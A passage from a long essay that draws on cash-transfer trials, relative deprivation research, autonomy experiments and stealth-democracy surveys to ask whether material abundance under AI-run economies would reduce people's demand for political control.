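Turnout rose mostly among people who started with less. In Alaska, the increases were largest among people with little education in Loeffler's study, and among the young and poor in James and colleagues'. Finland is a partial exception, because turnout did not rise among the people least likely to vote, though incomes in that sample were similar throughout. None of these studies compared people who went from comfortable to very comfortable with a similar group whose finances stayed the same. If money raises turnout mainly by relieving hardship, it should have little effect on people who are already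 secure. These studies don't show whether more money would eventually make such people less politically active.

### How far this is from abundance

These payments are small compared with what AI optimists describe. Barnett and colleagues imagined a government paying every adult more than $150,000 a year. OpenResearch's $12,000 a year is 8 percent of that, and the largest Alaskan dividend in Loeffler's data is little more than 1 percent. Hirvonen and colleagues think €560 a month, about 30 percent of Finland's median income, is probably near the upper limit of what rich countries could afford as a basic income today. Someone who receives $1,000 a month for three years also knows the payments will end, so it would be unwise to give up a job, a union or an interest in how the government is run.

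Most recipients kept their place in the economy. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* finds that Alaska's dividend had no effect on overall employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. In Finland, recipients who stayed unemployed made about as much effort to find work as the comparison group did. In the American trial, there was some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important. All these people lived in societies whose employers and governments still needed most adults, so these studies can't show how people would behave if that changed.

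Winning a large lottery prize comes closer to lifelong security, because the winner may never need to work again. But Doherty, Gerber and Green's 2006 study of American lottery winners examined their attitudes to redistribution, and a winner who turns against taxes may want just as much say in government as before. Winners are also far richer than most people around them, so hiring a lawyer or donating to a candidate can give them an advantage that they wouldn't have much of if everyone had won.

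Turnout is also a poor measure of the demand for control. Voting takes little effort, and many people do it out of habit or duty. Others might care a lot about who runs the local school but never vote because no candidate mentions it. Attendance at Weigel's town hall meetings in Congo was a better measure because it took much more effort.

The Cherokee payments could provide better evidence at little cost. Akee and colleagues studied voting in American elections, but the tribe also elects its own government. Researchers could examine whether people who grew up with the payments vote, stand or campaign more in tribal elections, where they have a more direct interest in how the tribe uses its casino money.

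A closer test would pay whole towns. Suppose researchers chose 40 towns of 5,000 adults each and randomly picked 20 to receive an unconditional $40,000 a year per adult for life. In all 40 towns, an outside body would take over one local matter, such as the school curriculum, and manage it well. Residents could regain control if enough of them attended several evening public meetings. Researchers would also ask residents privately how much they wanted control back. If comfort weakens the wish for control, people in the paid towns should say they want it less than people in the other towns do. If comfort weakens only their willingness to act, they should want control just as much but attend fewer meetings.

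The payments alone would cost $4 billion a year, while Finland's whole experiment had a budget of €20 million. Even with that money, the towns would be surrounded by an economy that still ran on human work, and residents who grew bored or worried could get a job in it.

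## Do people still feel wronged when everyone has enough?

The cash experiments tested what happens when people get more money. But people also compare what they have with what others have, so everyone can grow richer while many feel no better treated. Relative deprivation is the sense of having less than one deserves, judged against other people or one's own expectations. If people who have plenty still feel it, they have a motive for political action.

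### Promotion in the wartime army

The idea comes from surveys of American soldiers in the Second World War, which the sociologist Samuel Stouffer and his colleagues published in 1949 as *The American Soldier*. The researchers asked enlisted men whether a soldier with ability had a good chance of promotion. Harvard Magazine's *Samuel Stouffer* (2019) recounts that men in the Air Corps were more pessimistic than military policemen, although the Air Corps promoted people much faster. Stouffer thought each man was comparing himself with the men around him. An airman who hadn't been promoted knew many others who had, while a military policeman in the same position mostly knew men who were also waiting.

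Stouffer arrived at this explanation after seeing the answers and never measured the comparison. According to Pettigrew's *Samuel Stouffer and Relative Deprivation* (2015), a proper measure would need to capture whether people compare themselves or their group with someone else, conclude that they are worse off, and resent this as unfair. Someone who sees that his neighbour is richer but thinks she earned it is not relatively deprived.

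This partly supports the claim that comfort pacifies people. The military policemen rarely met airmen, so the airmen's faster promotions didn't bother them. The family in the flat would live among people with the same monthly payment, and might seldom think about the owners of AI companies. But the parents can also compare their lives with their old ones, and television and social media show them people far richer than anyone on their street.

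### Personal and group grievances

In 1966, the British sociologist W. G. Runciman distinguished people who feel they personally have too little from people who feel their group does. A woman who thinks she is underpaid can ask for a raise or find a second job. If she thinks employers underpay women, a raise for her alone would not fix that, so she has a reason to join others.

Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues tested this distinction in *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation*. They found more than 860 studies, but only 210, covering 186,073 people, measured relative deprivation in a way that fitted the theory. The average correlation between relative deprivation and outcomes ranging from poor health to protest was only 0.11 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). It was higher when researchers matched the grievance to the outcome, for example by using group grievances to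 predict collective action and personal ones to predict individual behaviour. Among the better-quality tests, the average was 0.23 for matched pairs and 0.11 for mismatched ones.

Pettigrew gives separate figures for collective action, which here includes striking, signing petitions, rioting and approving of political violence.

| How researchers measured the grievance | Average correlation with collective action |
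|---|---|
| Without group comparison, resentment or reliable measures | 0.065 |
| All tests | 0.153 |
| Group comparison with resentment, less reliable measures | 0.211 |
| Group comparison with resentment, reliable measures | 0.234 |

If half of a population resented its group's treatment and half of the population protested, 0.234 would mean that about 62 percent of the resentful people protested, compared with 38 percent of the others. That is a real difference, but many resentful people would still not protest.

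The group comparison seems to matter more here than the resentment. Across all the tests of collective action, measures that included feelings had no stronger a correlation (0.14) than measures of the perceived gap alone (0.15). However, few studies measured anger directly, and the nine projects that did found an average correlation of 0.34 across all outcomes.

Most of the data come from surveys taken at a single point in time, so they can't rule out that protest also causes grievance. For example, someone who goes to a march with a friend may learn there how badly the group is treated.

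Still, relative deprivation differs from poverty. In 26 studies that measured both relative deprivation and income, relative deprivation predicted outcomes better (0.18 against 0.12). Pettigrew adds that the better-off members of disadvantaged groups often protest more than the worst-off, partly because they have more contact with people outside the group. Similarly, the best-off Shia in Bahrain were about as likely to demonstrate as the poorest.

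### When progress stops

People can also compare what they have with what they expected to have. The American sociologist James Davies argued in 1962 that revolutions tend to come when a long period of improvement ends. People get used to rising living standards and expect the rise to continue. When it stops or reverses, they have less than they expected. Davies's theory is known as the J-curve, after the shape of its graph.

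Suppose a government raises everyone's payment by 5 percent a year for ten years and then freezes it. The payment is then 63 percent higher than at the start. But if people still expect 5 percent a year, after three more years they will think they should have 16 percent more than they do. On this theory, even very high incomes don't protect a government from people's anger, because people get used to the growth.

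Davies's examples included the Russian revolution of 1917 and Dorr's rebellion in Rhode Island in the 1840s, a fight over who could vote. But he chose cases in which people had rebelled, and growth often stalls without a rebellion. David Snyder and Charles Tilly examined collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960 and found that it did not fit the J-curve.

The political scientist Ted Gurr offered a more general model in *Why Men Rebel* (1970). People become discontented when they believe they are entitled to more than they think they can get and keep. Their discontent becomes political when they blame the government and come to see violence as justified and useful. The amount of violence depends on how strong and well organised the government and its opponents are. Gurr counted political influence among the things people can feel entitled to, so in his model a rich person can still feel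 deprived of it.

Gurr tested the model with national statistics such as economic growth and the cost of living. Pettigrew objects that these can't show what any individual felt. A recession may leave some people furious and others relieved that they kept their jobs.

Anger can also build without any setback. Hirschman and Rothschild (1973), in *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*, describe a driver stuck in the left lane of a tunnel where both lanes go the same way. When the right lane starts to move, the driver cheers up, expecting the left lane to move next. If only the right lane keeps moving, drivers in the left lane suspect foul play, and some eventually cross the double line. Similarly, people left behind by economic growth may at first be pleased by others' success because it suggests that their own turn is coming, which Hirschman and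 Rothschild call the tunnel effect.

In a 1961 survey in the favelas of Rio de Janeiro, nearly half of the residents said their own situation had got worse in the past five years, and another three in ten saw little change. Yet most said that industrial growth had benefited people like them, usually because someone else had found a job. The danger for rulers is that such patience can run out without warning, simply because time passes.

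Hirschman and Rothschild suggest that the soldiers may have gone through both stages. Stouffer's team surveyed them in 1944, but the rapid promotions in the Air Corps may have raised everyone's hopes earlier in the war.

The tunnel effect depends on people believing that they could follow those who are getting ahead. It is weak where ethnic or religious barriers divide people, and where they put success down to favouritism. Hirschman and Rothschild argue that people are more likely to suspect favouritism when a central authority decides who advances. If jobs disappeared and an AI system set everyone's income, the parents in the flat would have little reason to treat a neighbour's higher payment as a sign that their own would rise. People might therefore tolerate less inequality than they do in a market economy. One remedy would be to link everyone's payment to the profits of AI companies,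 so that everyone gained when the owners did.

### The house by the lake

Growth can't give everyone the best house in town. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called things "positional goods" if their value depends on other people having less of them. Examples include high rank, an unspoilt view, and a degree that impresses employers because few people have one.

Three families want the only house by a lake, and each will pay up to five times its yearly income. Then everyone's income rises tenfold.

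| Family | Income before | Highest bid before | Income after | Highest bid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | $120,000 | $600,000 | $1,200,000 | $6,000,000 |
| Lund | $80,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Reyes | $60,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 | $3,000,000 |

Before the change, the Lunds will pay at most $400,000 for the house, so the Khans get it for just over that. Afterwards, the Khans get it for just over $4 million. Both prices equal about 40 months of their income at the time. All three families can buy far more food, travel and medicine than before, but the Lunds and the Reyeses are no closer to living by the lake.

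Equal incomes wouldn't solve the problem. If every family had $600,000 a year and no other wealth, all three would bid the same $3 million, and someone would have to choose between them by lottery, waiting list or official decision. The families would have a strong reason to care who makes the rules. AI might build more lakes or design convincing virtual ones, but it couldn't give everyone the best lake.

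Some people say they would accept a lower income to be ahead of others. The American researchers Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000. A third chose the smaller income that put them ahead. When all the amounts were four times as large, 48 percent did.

Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, note that most such surveys used small groups of students or other easily recruited people. In December 2022 they gave 1,552 people in Germany a similar choice, and told them that prices would be the same in both worlds. Again, about a third (32.8 percent) said they would rather have €3,000 a month when others had €2,000 than €4,000 when others had €6,000. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose the lower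 income, which suggests that the question measures concern about rank.

Both surveys contain hints that people care more about rank when they are more comfortable. In Solnick and Hemenway's survey, more people chose rank when the incomes on offer were higher. In the German survey, people satisfied with their income were somewhat more likely to choose rank, though this result was statistically significant only in the analysis with all the controls. Behringer and colleagues suggest that people who feel short of money choose the larger sum because they need it. If so, abundance would free people to care more about rank. However, these were hypothetical choices about income.

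### Status and voting

In *The Politics of Social Status*, Gidron and Hall argue that economic and cultural changes together made many people, especially working-class men, anxious about their place in society, which led them to support the populist right. According to Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far right political parties*, Gidron and Hall found that men without a college degree in many European countries and the United States rated their social status much lower than such men did in the early 1990s. Most of these countries had become richer since then, so growth did not prevent the decline. But people may rate their status low because they earn less than others, which makes it hard to separate respect from money.

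The political scientist Diana Mutz argued that a sense of threatened status, not economic hardship, explained support for Donald Trump in 2016. She surveyed the same Americans in two elections and, according to *Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support*, found that people who came to feel more threatened also moved towards the Republican candidate, while changes in their personal finances made no significant difference. Her comparison covers only one election cycle, so it can't rule out the effect of decades of economic decline.

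In *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote*, Morgan (2018) reanalysed the data and concluded that economic interests could have mattered at least as much as status threat. Morgan argued that the two motives were too entangled to separate with a single survey. A voter who wants less trade with China, for example, may be worried about America's standing, about losing a job, or about both. Mutz (2018) defended the original analysis in *Response to Morgan*.

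In a rich automated economy, a generous payment would leave these voters' main grievance in place if Mutz is right, but it might remove much of it if economic interests mattered as much as Morgan thinks they could have. The existing data don't show which view is closer to the truth.

### Fear of a permanent underclass

Some people expect AI to make everyone's social rank permanent. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, a 2026 essay, describes a popular version of this fear, in which AI takes over all white-collar work within a few years and nobody can rise through talent any more. Laine's forecast of a static society is similar. According to the essay, people cope by telling themselves they can still escape if they save hard or join a leading AI company.

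The essay argues that they are wrong, because a government that can rely on machines would need rich shareholders as little as it needs workers, and could take the shareholders' property. Everyone might still live comfortably on welfare. The essay compares such a life to a cage too big for its occupants to see the bars.

Much of the fear of a world of abundance is about being stuck in one's position. The common reply that even the poorest people would be rich addresses only the worry about poverty.

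People who believe they can leave a low rank probably feel this grievance as individuals, not as a group. Someone who hopes to move up by buying shares has little reason to organise with people who can't buy them. According to research that Smith and colleagues review, people feel deprived as a group when they see their position as illegitimate, can't leave the group, and don't expect improvement without a collective challenge. A permanent rank would meet the second condition and probably the third. People might therefore become more willing to act together while losing the leverage they need to succeed.

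To feel wronged, people would also have to see the arrangement as unfair. In New Zealand, Danny Osborne and Chris Sibley found that feeling their group was deprived did less to mobilise people who believed the existing system was fair. If children grew up learning that the AI systems shared everything out impartially, they might notice the gap between themselves and the owners without resenting it.

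The speed of the change may matter too. The sociologist Robin Williams predicted in 1975 that deprivation would lead to sustained protest mainly when a large, cohesive group that had recently gained power suddenly lost prestige or influence, and the authorities looked weak or divided. Workers whom AI replaced within a year or two might fit much of that description, but people who lost their influence over several decades, under a government with excellent surveillance, would not.

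### What would they ask for?

People who have enough can still feel wronged without demanding control. Suppose an official gives the house by the lake to the Khans, and the Reyeses think this is unfair. The Reyeses could ask for a higher payment than their neighbours so that they win next time, ask the government to tax whoever gets the house and share out the money, or back a leader who promises such houses to people like them. They could also ask for an elected board to decide how the town allocates its best houses, which is the only one of these remedies that would give them and their neighbours a continuing say.

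Group resentment often takes the form of hostility to other groups. Pettigrew and Reeve Vanneman found that white Americans who felt their group was deprived were more likely to vote for George Wallace, a segregationist who ran for president in 1968, and against black candidates for mayor in several cities. In the meta-analysis, group resentment correlated at 0.32 with attitudes such as prejudice and nationalism, and at 0.21 with collective action measured to a similar standard. Attitudes are easier to predict than actions, so the difference may exaggerate how much more readily resentment leads to hostility than to collective action. But these results give no reason to expect that aggrieved people will mainly want to share power.

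Some people who feel wronged may not want to take part in politics at all. Pettigrew reports that people in Western Europe who feel relatively deprived pay less attention to politics and feel less able to influence it. They are also poorer on average, which could partly explain both findings.

Trump's victory may not be good evidence that insecure people want a dominant leader, because people's politics affect whom they see as dominant. In *When do people prefer dominant over prestigious political leaders?*, liberals were more likely to rate Trump as dominant and Hillary Clinton as prestigious, so many Trump voters may not have thought they were choosing a strongman. Populist campaigns also promise people more control, as Britain's campaign to leave the European Union did with its slogan "take back control".

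Grievance leads most directly to a demand for control when people feel insulted by being denied a say. A vote can mark someone as a full member of society even when it changes little. Members of Qatar's Al Murrah tribe protested when they were excluded from electing a nearly powerless council, probably because other citizens could vote.

AI could remove this source of grievance without giving anyone more control. If the systems running the school and the neighbourhood ignored every family equally, the parents in the flat would have no better-treated neighbours to compare themselves with. They could still compare their influence with what they remember having, but their children would have no such memory.

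## Do people value control for its own sake?

Someone who resents having no vote may mostly want the respect that comes with one. Other people want a say because they expect it to bring better schools or lower taxes. If AI systems ran the schools well and treated everyone alike, neither motive would give people much reason to demand control, unless they also valued control for its own sake. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people do, mostly with small private decisions such as whose quiz answer to bet on.

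### Needing autonomy

The American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began developing self-determination theory in the 1970s. They argue that everyone has three psychological needs, and that people do badly when any of them goes unmet. Competence is the feeling of being able to cope with life's demands and to have an effect. Relatedness is the feeling of being close to other people and cared for by them. Autonomy is acting from one's own will.

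Autonomy in this sense differs from independence, and *Self-Determination as a Psychological and Positive Youth Development Construct* also distinguishes it from selfishness and freedom of choice. A woman who joins her parents' bakery because she believes in it is autonomous, even though she is doing what they hoped. Her brother, who moves abroad only because he would feel ashamed to stay, is more independent but less autonomous.

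This definition weakens the link between autonomy and political control. A mother who agrees with how an AI system runs the local school can send her children there willingly, so she may feel autonomous without having any power to change the school. If she disagreed, her lack of power would be a problem for her, and a vote might not solve it because she could be outvoted.

The theory is also about what people need, which may differ from what they ask for. In a study published in 2015, Beiwen Chen and co-authors surveyed more than 1,000 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Those who felt autonomous tended to be better off psychologically, whether or not they said they wanted more autonomy. If this is right, people could stop demanding autonomy and still suffer without it.

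Researchers still dispute whether the three needs are the same in every culture, although cross-cultural studies generally support their importance, according to *Relatedness as a contextual catalyst in motor learning*. In the best-known challenge, a 1999 study by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, White American children worked hardest at word puzzles they had chosen themselves, while Asian American children worked hardest at puzzles they believed their mothers had chosen. Defenders of the theory reply that a child who trusts her mother can make her mother's choice her own. This reply fits the theory's definition of autonomy, but it makes the theory harder to test because almost any contented person could count as autonomous. Most of the evidence also comes from questionnaires that ask people both how autonomous and how happy they feel, and a cheerful person may rate both highly.

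### Money or autonomy?

Fischer and Boer (2011), in *What Is More Important for National Well-Being*, avoided that problem by combining data from different sources. They collected studies of psychological distress, anxiety and burnout covering 420,599 people in 63 societies, then compared the national averages with each country's wealth and individualism. The table shows the results for emotional exhaustion, a part of burnout, scored from 0 to 100. Each figure is the change in score associated with a country being roughly one standard deviation wealthier or more individualistic.

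| National characteristic | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | −3.3 | −1.0 (could be chance) |
| Individualism | −4.6 | −4.1 |

Individualism was the better predictor for the other measures too. Fischer and Boer conclude that money improves well-being mainly by giving people more autonomy.

This goes further than their data allow. Individualism is a feature of a national culture, and they did not measure how much autonomy each person had. Their index includes Inglehart's scale of survival values, which draws on a question about happiness, so part of the link with well-being is built in. For distress and exhaustion, the link with individualism was also strong in poor countries and weak in rich ones. The researchers advise caution about this pattern, but it gives little support to the idea that people need autonomy more once they have plenty of money. Also, people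 in an individualistic country choose their own jobs and spouses, which they could do under a government they had no power to change.

### Plants and film nights

Experiments can show more directly what happens when people gain control. *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (Langer and Rodin, 1976) describes the most famous one, which took place in a Connecticut nursing home. The administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves. They could choose a plant to look after and decide which night to watch a film. On another floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents. Nurses watered these residents' plants, and the staff chose their film night.

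Three weeks later, the residents with more responsibility were more alert and active than the others. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* reports that their average happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65, while on the other floor it fell from 5.99 to 5.84. These figures cover only 45 people, about half of those in the experiment.

Rodin and Langer returned after 18 months and reported that 7 of the 47 residents given more responsibility had died, compared with 13 of the 44 others. This result made the study famous, but Hall explains in *Hotels and houseplants* that a later correction cut the test statistic from 3.14 to 1.73. If the plants and choices had no effect on survival, a gap this large would still arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. Hall concludes that there was no true effect on mortality, and the psychologist James Coyne calls any effect "likely spurious".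 The corrected figure doesn't prove that there was no effect, but the result isn't reliable evidence of one.

A more basic weakness affects the happiness results as well. The researchers assigned one whole floor to each treatment instead of assigning residents individually. If one floor had kinder nurses or better light, its residents might have done better anyway.

Richard Schulz ran a better-designed study at about the same time, with 40 residents of a retirement home in North Carolina. Students visited three groups of ten. Residents in the first group chose when the visits happened and how long they lasted. The second group got the same visits without choosing them, but knew when to expect them. The third group's visits were unannounced, and the remaining ten residents had no visits. After two months, the residents who controlled the visits were healthier and happier than those with unannounced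 visits or none, but no better off than those who only knew the schedule. The benefit may therefore have come from predictability, which a well-run AI system could provide without giving anyone a say.

The study is also the best evidence on what happens when control ends. In a follow-up published in 1978, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the visits stopped. The two groups that had benefited had declined sharply in health and enthusiasm for life, while the others had stayed fairly stable. Psychologists often cite this as evidence that losing control is worse than never having it. But the residents who had known the schedule without controlling it declined too, so the harm may have come from losing a reliable pleasure. With ten people in each group, a few illnesses could also have changed the averages a lot.

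Larger studies of people's sense of control can't settle the matter. *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality* followed a national sample for 12 years and found that people with a stronger sense of control were less likely to die, even after adjusting for age and other differences. But people who are becoming ill have good reason to feel less in control, and adjustments rarely account for this fully. *Awareness of Age-Related Change as a Behavioral Determinant of Survival Time* found no significant effect of control on survival among very old people, and some sign that fatalism might help them live longer.

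### What people pay to decide

People may feel better when they have control without wanting it enough to give something up for it. Economists have tried to measure how much people will pay for control. This is difficult because people may keep a decision for themselves only because they expect to make it better than anyone else would.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had each participant look briefly at quiz questions and estimate how likely she was to answer her own correctly and how likely her partner was to answer his. She learned only afterward that she could bet on one of them and win $20 if that person was right. Suppose she gave herself a 55 percent chance and her partner 60 percent. By her own estimates, a bet on herself is worth $11 on average and a bet on her partner $12, so she gives up $1 in expected winnings if she bets on herself.

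Participants bet on themselves in 64.9 percent of decisions. If they had cared only about money, they would have done so in 56.4 percent, a figure that allows for overconfidence. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 percent of the expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

People differ widely around the average. In a 2012 draft, Owens and colleagues report that over 80 percent of participants bet on themselves whenever the expected cost was below their own fixed limit. The most common limit was zero. More than a quarter of participants would pay something for control, and some would pay to avoid it. Those who paid may also have wanted the satisfaction of earning the prize themselves, which isn't quite the same as wanting to decide.

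In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz tested more directly how much people value making decisions. One participant, the principal, had the right to choose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort cost more but made the project more likely to succeed. The principal could instead leave these choices to another participant, the agent, and had to name the lowest effort from the agent at which they would do so. At that level, the principal should find keeping the decision and giving it up equally attractive.

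Each option amounts to a lottery, with a known chance of a known payment. The principals later put a cash value on the same lotteries when they no longer had a decision to keep or give up. Suppose a principal values the lottery from keeping the decision at $12 and the one from giving it up at $14. The two were equally attractive when the decision was at stake, so having the decision must have been worth $2. On average, the lottery from giving up the decision was worth 16.7 percent more, as in this example. Distrust of the agent can't easily explain the gap, because principals named the agent's effort instead of guessing it. Unlike in the quiz experiment, a large majority of participants valued control for itself.

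Some people outside the laboratory also seem to give up income for control. The economist Barton Hamilton found in 2000 that Americans who had run their own business for ten years typically earned 35 percent less than they would have as employees. Matthias Benz and Bruno Frey later found that self-employed people in many countries were more satisfied with their work, largely because they had more independence. Business owners may under-report their income or overestimate their chances of success, so the 35 percent figure probably overstates how much they value independence.

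These people were buying control over their own affairs, but political decisions are shared. In a later experiment, teams that reached decisions smoothly valued the right to decide much less than individuals did, often not at all. Teams whose members disagreed valued it very highly. If this carries over to politics, people may care most about having a say when they are in conflict with each other, and abundance might remove some of those conflicts.

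### How much influence is enough?

A citizen's share of political control is tiny. Suppose a voter has $10,000 a year at stake in what the government does and would pay 15 percent of that, or $1,500, to make all the decisions herself. If she valued influence in proportion to its size, a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election would be worth $0.00015 to her. On this reasoning, the premiums economists have measured give people almost no reason to want a vote.

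But people don't seem to value influence in proportion to its size. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites a 2016 study by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, in which people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did unless they could adjust the result slightly. The participants were forecasting students' test scores, and those who could move the algorithm's forecast by only two points accepted it about as readily as those who could move it by ten.

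This could explain why people value a vote that almost never matters. It also suggests that token influence might satisfy them. The parents in the flat might be much happier with the AI system that runs the school if they could pick one book on the reading list, even though the system would still decide everything else.

Alternatively, people may mainly want others to leave them alone. *Don't patronize me!* also cites experiments by Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel, whose participants preferred that nobody else affect their payoff. Voting doesn't provide that, since it gives every citizen a little power over all the others. People with this preference might be happier under an AI system that rarely interfered with them than in a democracy that often did. However, these participants were reacting to interference by other people, and may feel differently about interference by a machine.

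### Are Swiss voters happier?

Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer looked for evidence that people value political control itself. They use the term procedural utility for the satisfaction people get from how a decision is made, whatever its result. Switzerland was a good place to test the idea because its 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a referendum or propose a law.

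In 2000, Frey and Stutzer published an analysis of interviews with more than 6,000 Swiss residents. They rated each canton's direct democracy from 1 to 6. With each additional point, the share of people who gave their life satisfaction the highest possible score was about 2.8 percentage points higher. Direct democracy might raise satisfaction only by leading to better policies. To test this, Frey and Stutzer compared citizens with foreign residents, who use the same roads and schools but can't vote in national or, generally, cantonal referendums. Foreigners were also more satisfied in the more democratic cantons, but the difference was much smaller than among citizens. Frey and Stutzer concluded that citizens benefit from the right to take part, whether or not they use it.

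The comparison is clever, but citizens and foreigners differ in more than the right to vote. Direct democracy is also generally stronger in German-speaking cantons than in French-speaking ones, and people in different language regions may answer questions about life satisfaction differently. In 2008, David Dorn and co-authors analysed newer Swiss data and found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction after accounting for language and religion.

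The evidence that political control makes people happier is much weaker than the evidence that they value private control. Even if Frey and Stutzer are right that people benefit from a right they have, their study doesn't show that people would fight to get or keep it.

### Leaning on a strong authority

Losing personal control could even make people less inclined to demand political control. According to compensatory control theory, which Aaron Kay and co-authors proposed in 2008, people need to believe that the world is orderly. When they feel unable to control their own lives, they find it reassuring to think that something else is in charge, such as God or a strong government.

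Kay and co-authors asked some participants to recall an event they couldn't control and others to recall one they could. Those who recalled lacking control expressed more belief in a God who controls events. In another experiment, people who recalled lacking control more readily defended their country's political system. In survey data from 67 countries, people who felt less in control of their lives were more likely to want the government to take responsibility for providing for everyone. But people with little control over their lives are often poor, which is a more obvious reason to want that.

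In 2018, Suzanne Hoogeveen and co-authors, including Kay, repeated the experiment on belief in God with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. They published their methods and planned analyses in advance, and found no effect in either country. Americans who generally felt less in control did believe more in a controlling God, but there was no such link among the Dutch. Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder tested a related claim, that people who feel a loss of control see patterns in random images, and found no such effect across several experiments.

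These failures aren't direct evidence about whether people who lack control turn to governments. But the original experiments on government used the same kind of brief memory exercise, so they are weak evidence too. Recalling one bad event for a few minutes is also very different from spending years without influence. The theory might be right about people whose lives have become chaotic, but there is little good evidence either way.

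If the theory is right, it would apply less to a family that runs its own life comfortably than to people who have just lost their jobs. The family would need less reassurance from a strong authority, though this wouldn't necessarily make it want a say in government.

### Choice at home, none over the system

The family in the flat could have a lot of private control. The parents could decide what to eat, where to travel, whom to see and how to spend their days, probably more freely than most people with jobs can now. The nursing-home residents had a similar kind of control on a much smaller scale. They chose plants and film nights, but no one offered them a say over the home's budget or staff. If they did benefit, control over daily life helped them even without power over the institution.

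Together with the experiments on betting and delegation, this suggests that many people would feel reasonably satisfied with wide choice in their private lives and no say over the system. A generous, unelected system could largely satisfy the wish for control that researchers have measured best. This supports the pacification claim more than one might expect, though on this account people stay quiet as much because of freedom in private life as because of material comfort.

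But private choices depend on public decisions. If the system that runs the school started setting the children's bedtimes, the parents would lose a choice at home and have no way to get it back. People who had never cared about politics could then want political control to protect their private lives. Whoever ran the system would have a reason to leave home life alone, or to change it too gradually for most families to notice.

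## How much say over government do people want?

People who want political power only to protect their private lives may seldom wish to use it. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argue that most Americans fit this description and would rather not make political decisions, advise the people who do, or hear much about the details.

### Democracy out of sight

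*Stealth Democracy* is named after the stealth bomber, which everyone knows exists although ordinary radar rarely detects it. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse think people want democratic procedures to exist but stay out of sight until something goes wrong. People dislike politics, but they dislike self-enriching decision-makers even more. On this account, Americans who favour giving ordinary people more power mainly want to restrain selfish politicians, and would happily leave government to somebody they could trust.

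*The Perils of Voice and The Desire for Stealth Democracy* (Theiss-Morse, 2002) draws on focus groups and a 1998 national survey. Eighty-six percent of respondents wanted elected officials to talk less and deal with the country's main problems, and 60 percent agreed that compromise in politics amounts to betraying one's principles. Respondents also answered two questions about whether government would run better if it left decisions to successful business people or to unelected experts.

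Many people seem to find debate pointless because they think everyone already agrees. Eighty percent believed there was wide agreement on the country's most important problem, but only 6.5 percent named crime, the most common answer.

Focus group participants also gave reasons for staying out of politics that bear on the pacification claim. Carol attended a city council meeting for a class and never went back. "Wheel of Fortune is on," she said. "I'm comfortable. It's cold out." Gary said people had to work eight hours a day to pay their bills and couldn't worry about what was happening across town. Abundance would strengthen Carol's reason for staying home but remove Gary's.

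Hibbing and Theiss-Morse also point out that trust in government reached a forty-year high after the attacks of 11 September 2001, while power was moving from Congress towards the president and the military. They concede that patriotism caused most of the rise, so it is weak support for their view. The survey answers are also open to doubt, because a person who wants politicians to stop bickering may still want a say in what they do.

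### An invitation from Congress

Neblo, Esterling and colleagues (2010), in *Who Wants To Deliberate—And Why?*, tested the argument more directly. If people take part only to keep politicians honest, they should lose interest when politics becomes cleaner. In September 2008, the researchers asked 404 Americans how interested they would be in getting involved if self-serving officials and special interests had less influence, and then if those groups had more. Only 8 percent were less interested in cleaner politics, as the stealth theory predicts. Sixty-two percent were more interested, and 30 percent gave the same answer both times.

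Neblo and colleagues also wrote statements that reversed the original ones, for example that the people and their representatives, not unelected experts, should have the final say. Agreement with these was very high. The two sets of answers were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.07), though one would expect people who accepted the reversed statements to reject the originals. The typical respondent agreed with five of the eight statements. Neblo and colleagues think the original statements measure what people would settle for as an improvement on politics they consider corrupt, and the reversed ones measure how people think democracy should work.

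Other survey wordings also draw support for popular control. In December 2025, YouGov found that 61 percent of Americans completely or mostly agreed that the people should make most political decisions, "not experts or elites". The word "elites" probably encourages agreement, just as "politicians" makes experts sound attractive.

People's behavior when they get the chance is better evidence. In 2006, Neblo and colleagues offered people in 13 congressional districts an hour-long online discussion of immigration with their own member of Congress. Participants also had to read background material and complete four surveys. Sixty-five percent agreed in principle. The researchers invited a random selection of those who had agreed, and 34 percent of them turned up. These figures imply that about 22 of every 100 people approached would have taken part if everyone who agreed had been invited.

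About 22 of every 100 people would have taken part, which is a lot for people who supposedly hate politics. Those who agreed more with the stealth statements were also more likely to accept the offer in principle, which the stealth theory would not predict. But most people would still not have taken part, and the offer was unusually attractive because it took only an hour at home and someone powerful was listening. The result therefore doesn't show that a fifth of Americans would go to a council meeting every month.

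People with jobs were much less willing to take part, with odds of agreeing less than half those of otherwise similar people without jobs. People with higher incomes were also slightly less willing. If these patterns carried over to an economy run by AI, free time would make people more willing to take part, while comfort would make them slightly less willing.

Some people who seem uninterested in politics may still care who holds power, because they want a leader who fights for their side. *Are Stealth Democrats Really Committed to Democracy?* (2022) found that a substantial part of the American electorate still preferred stealth democracy, but that many of these people would also support leaders who bent the rules for their supporters and acted aggressively against opponents.

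### Keeping control in reserve

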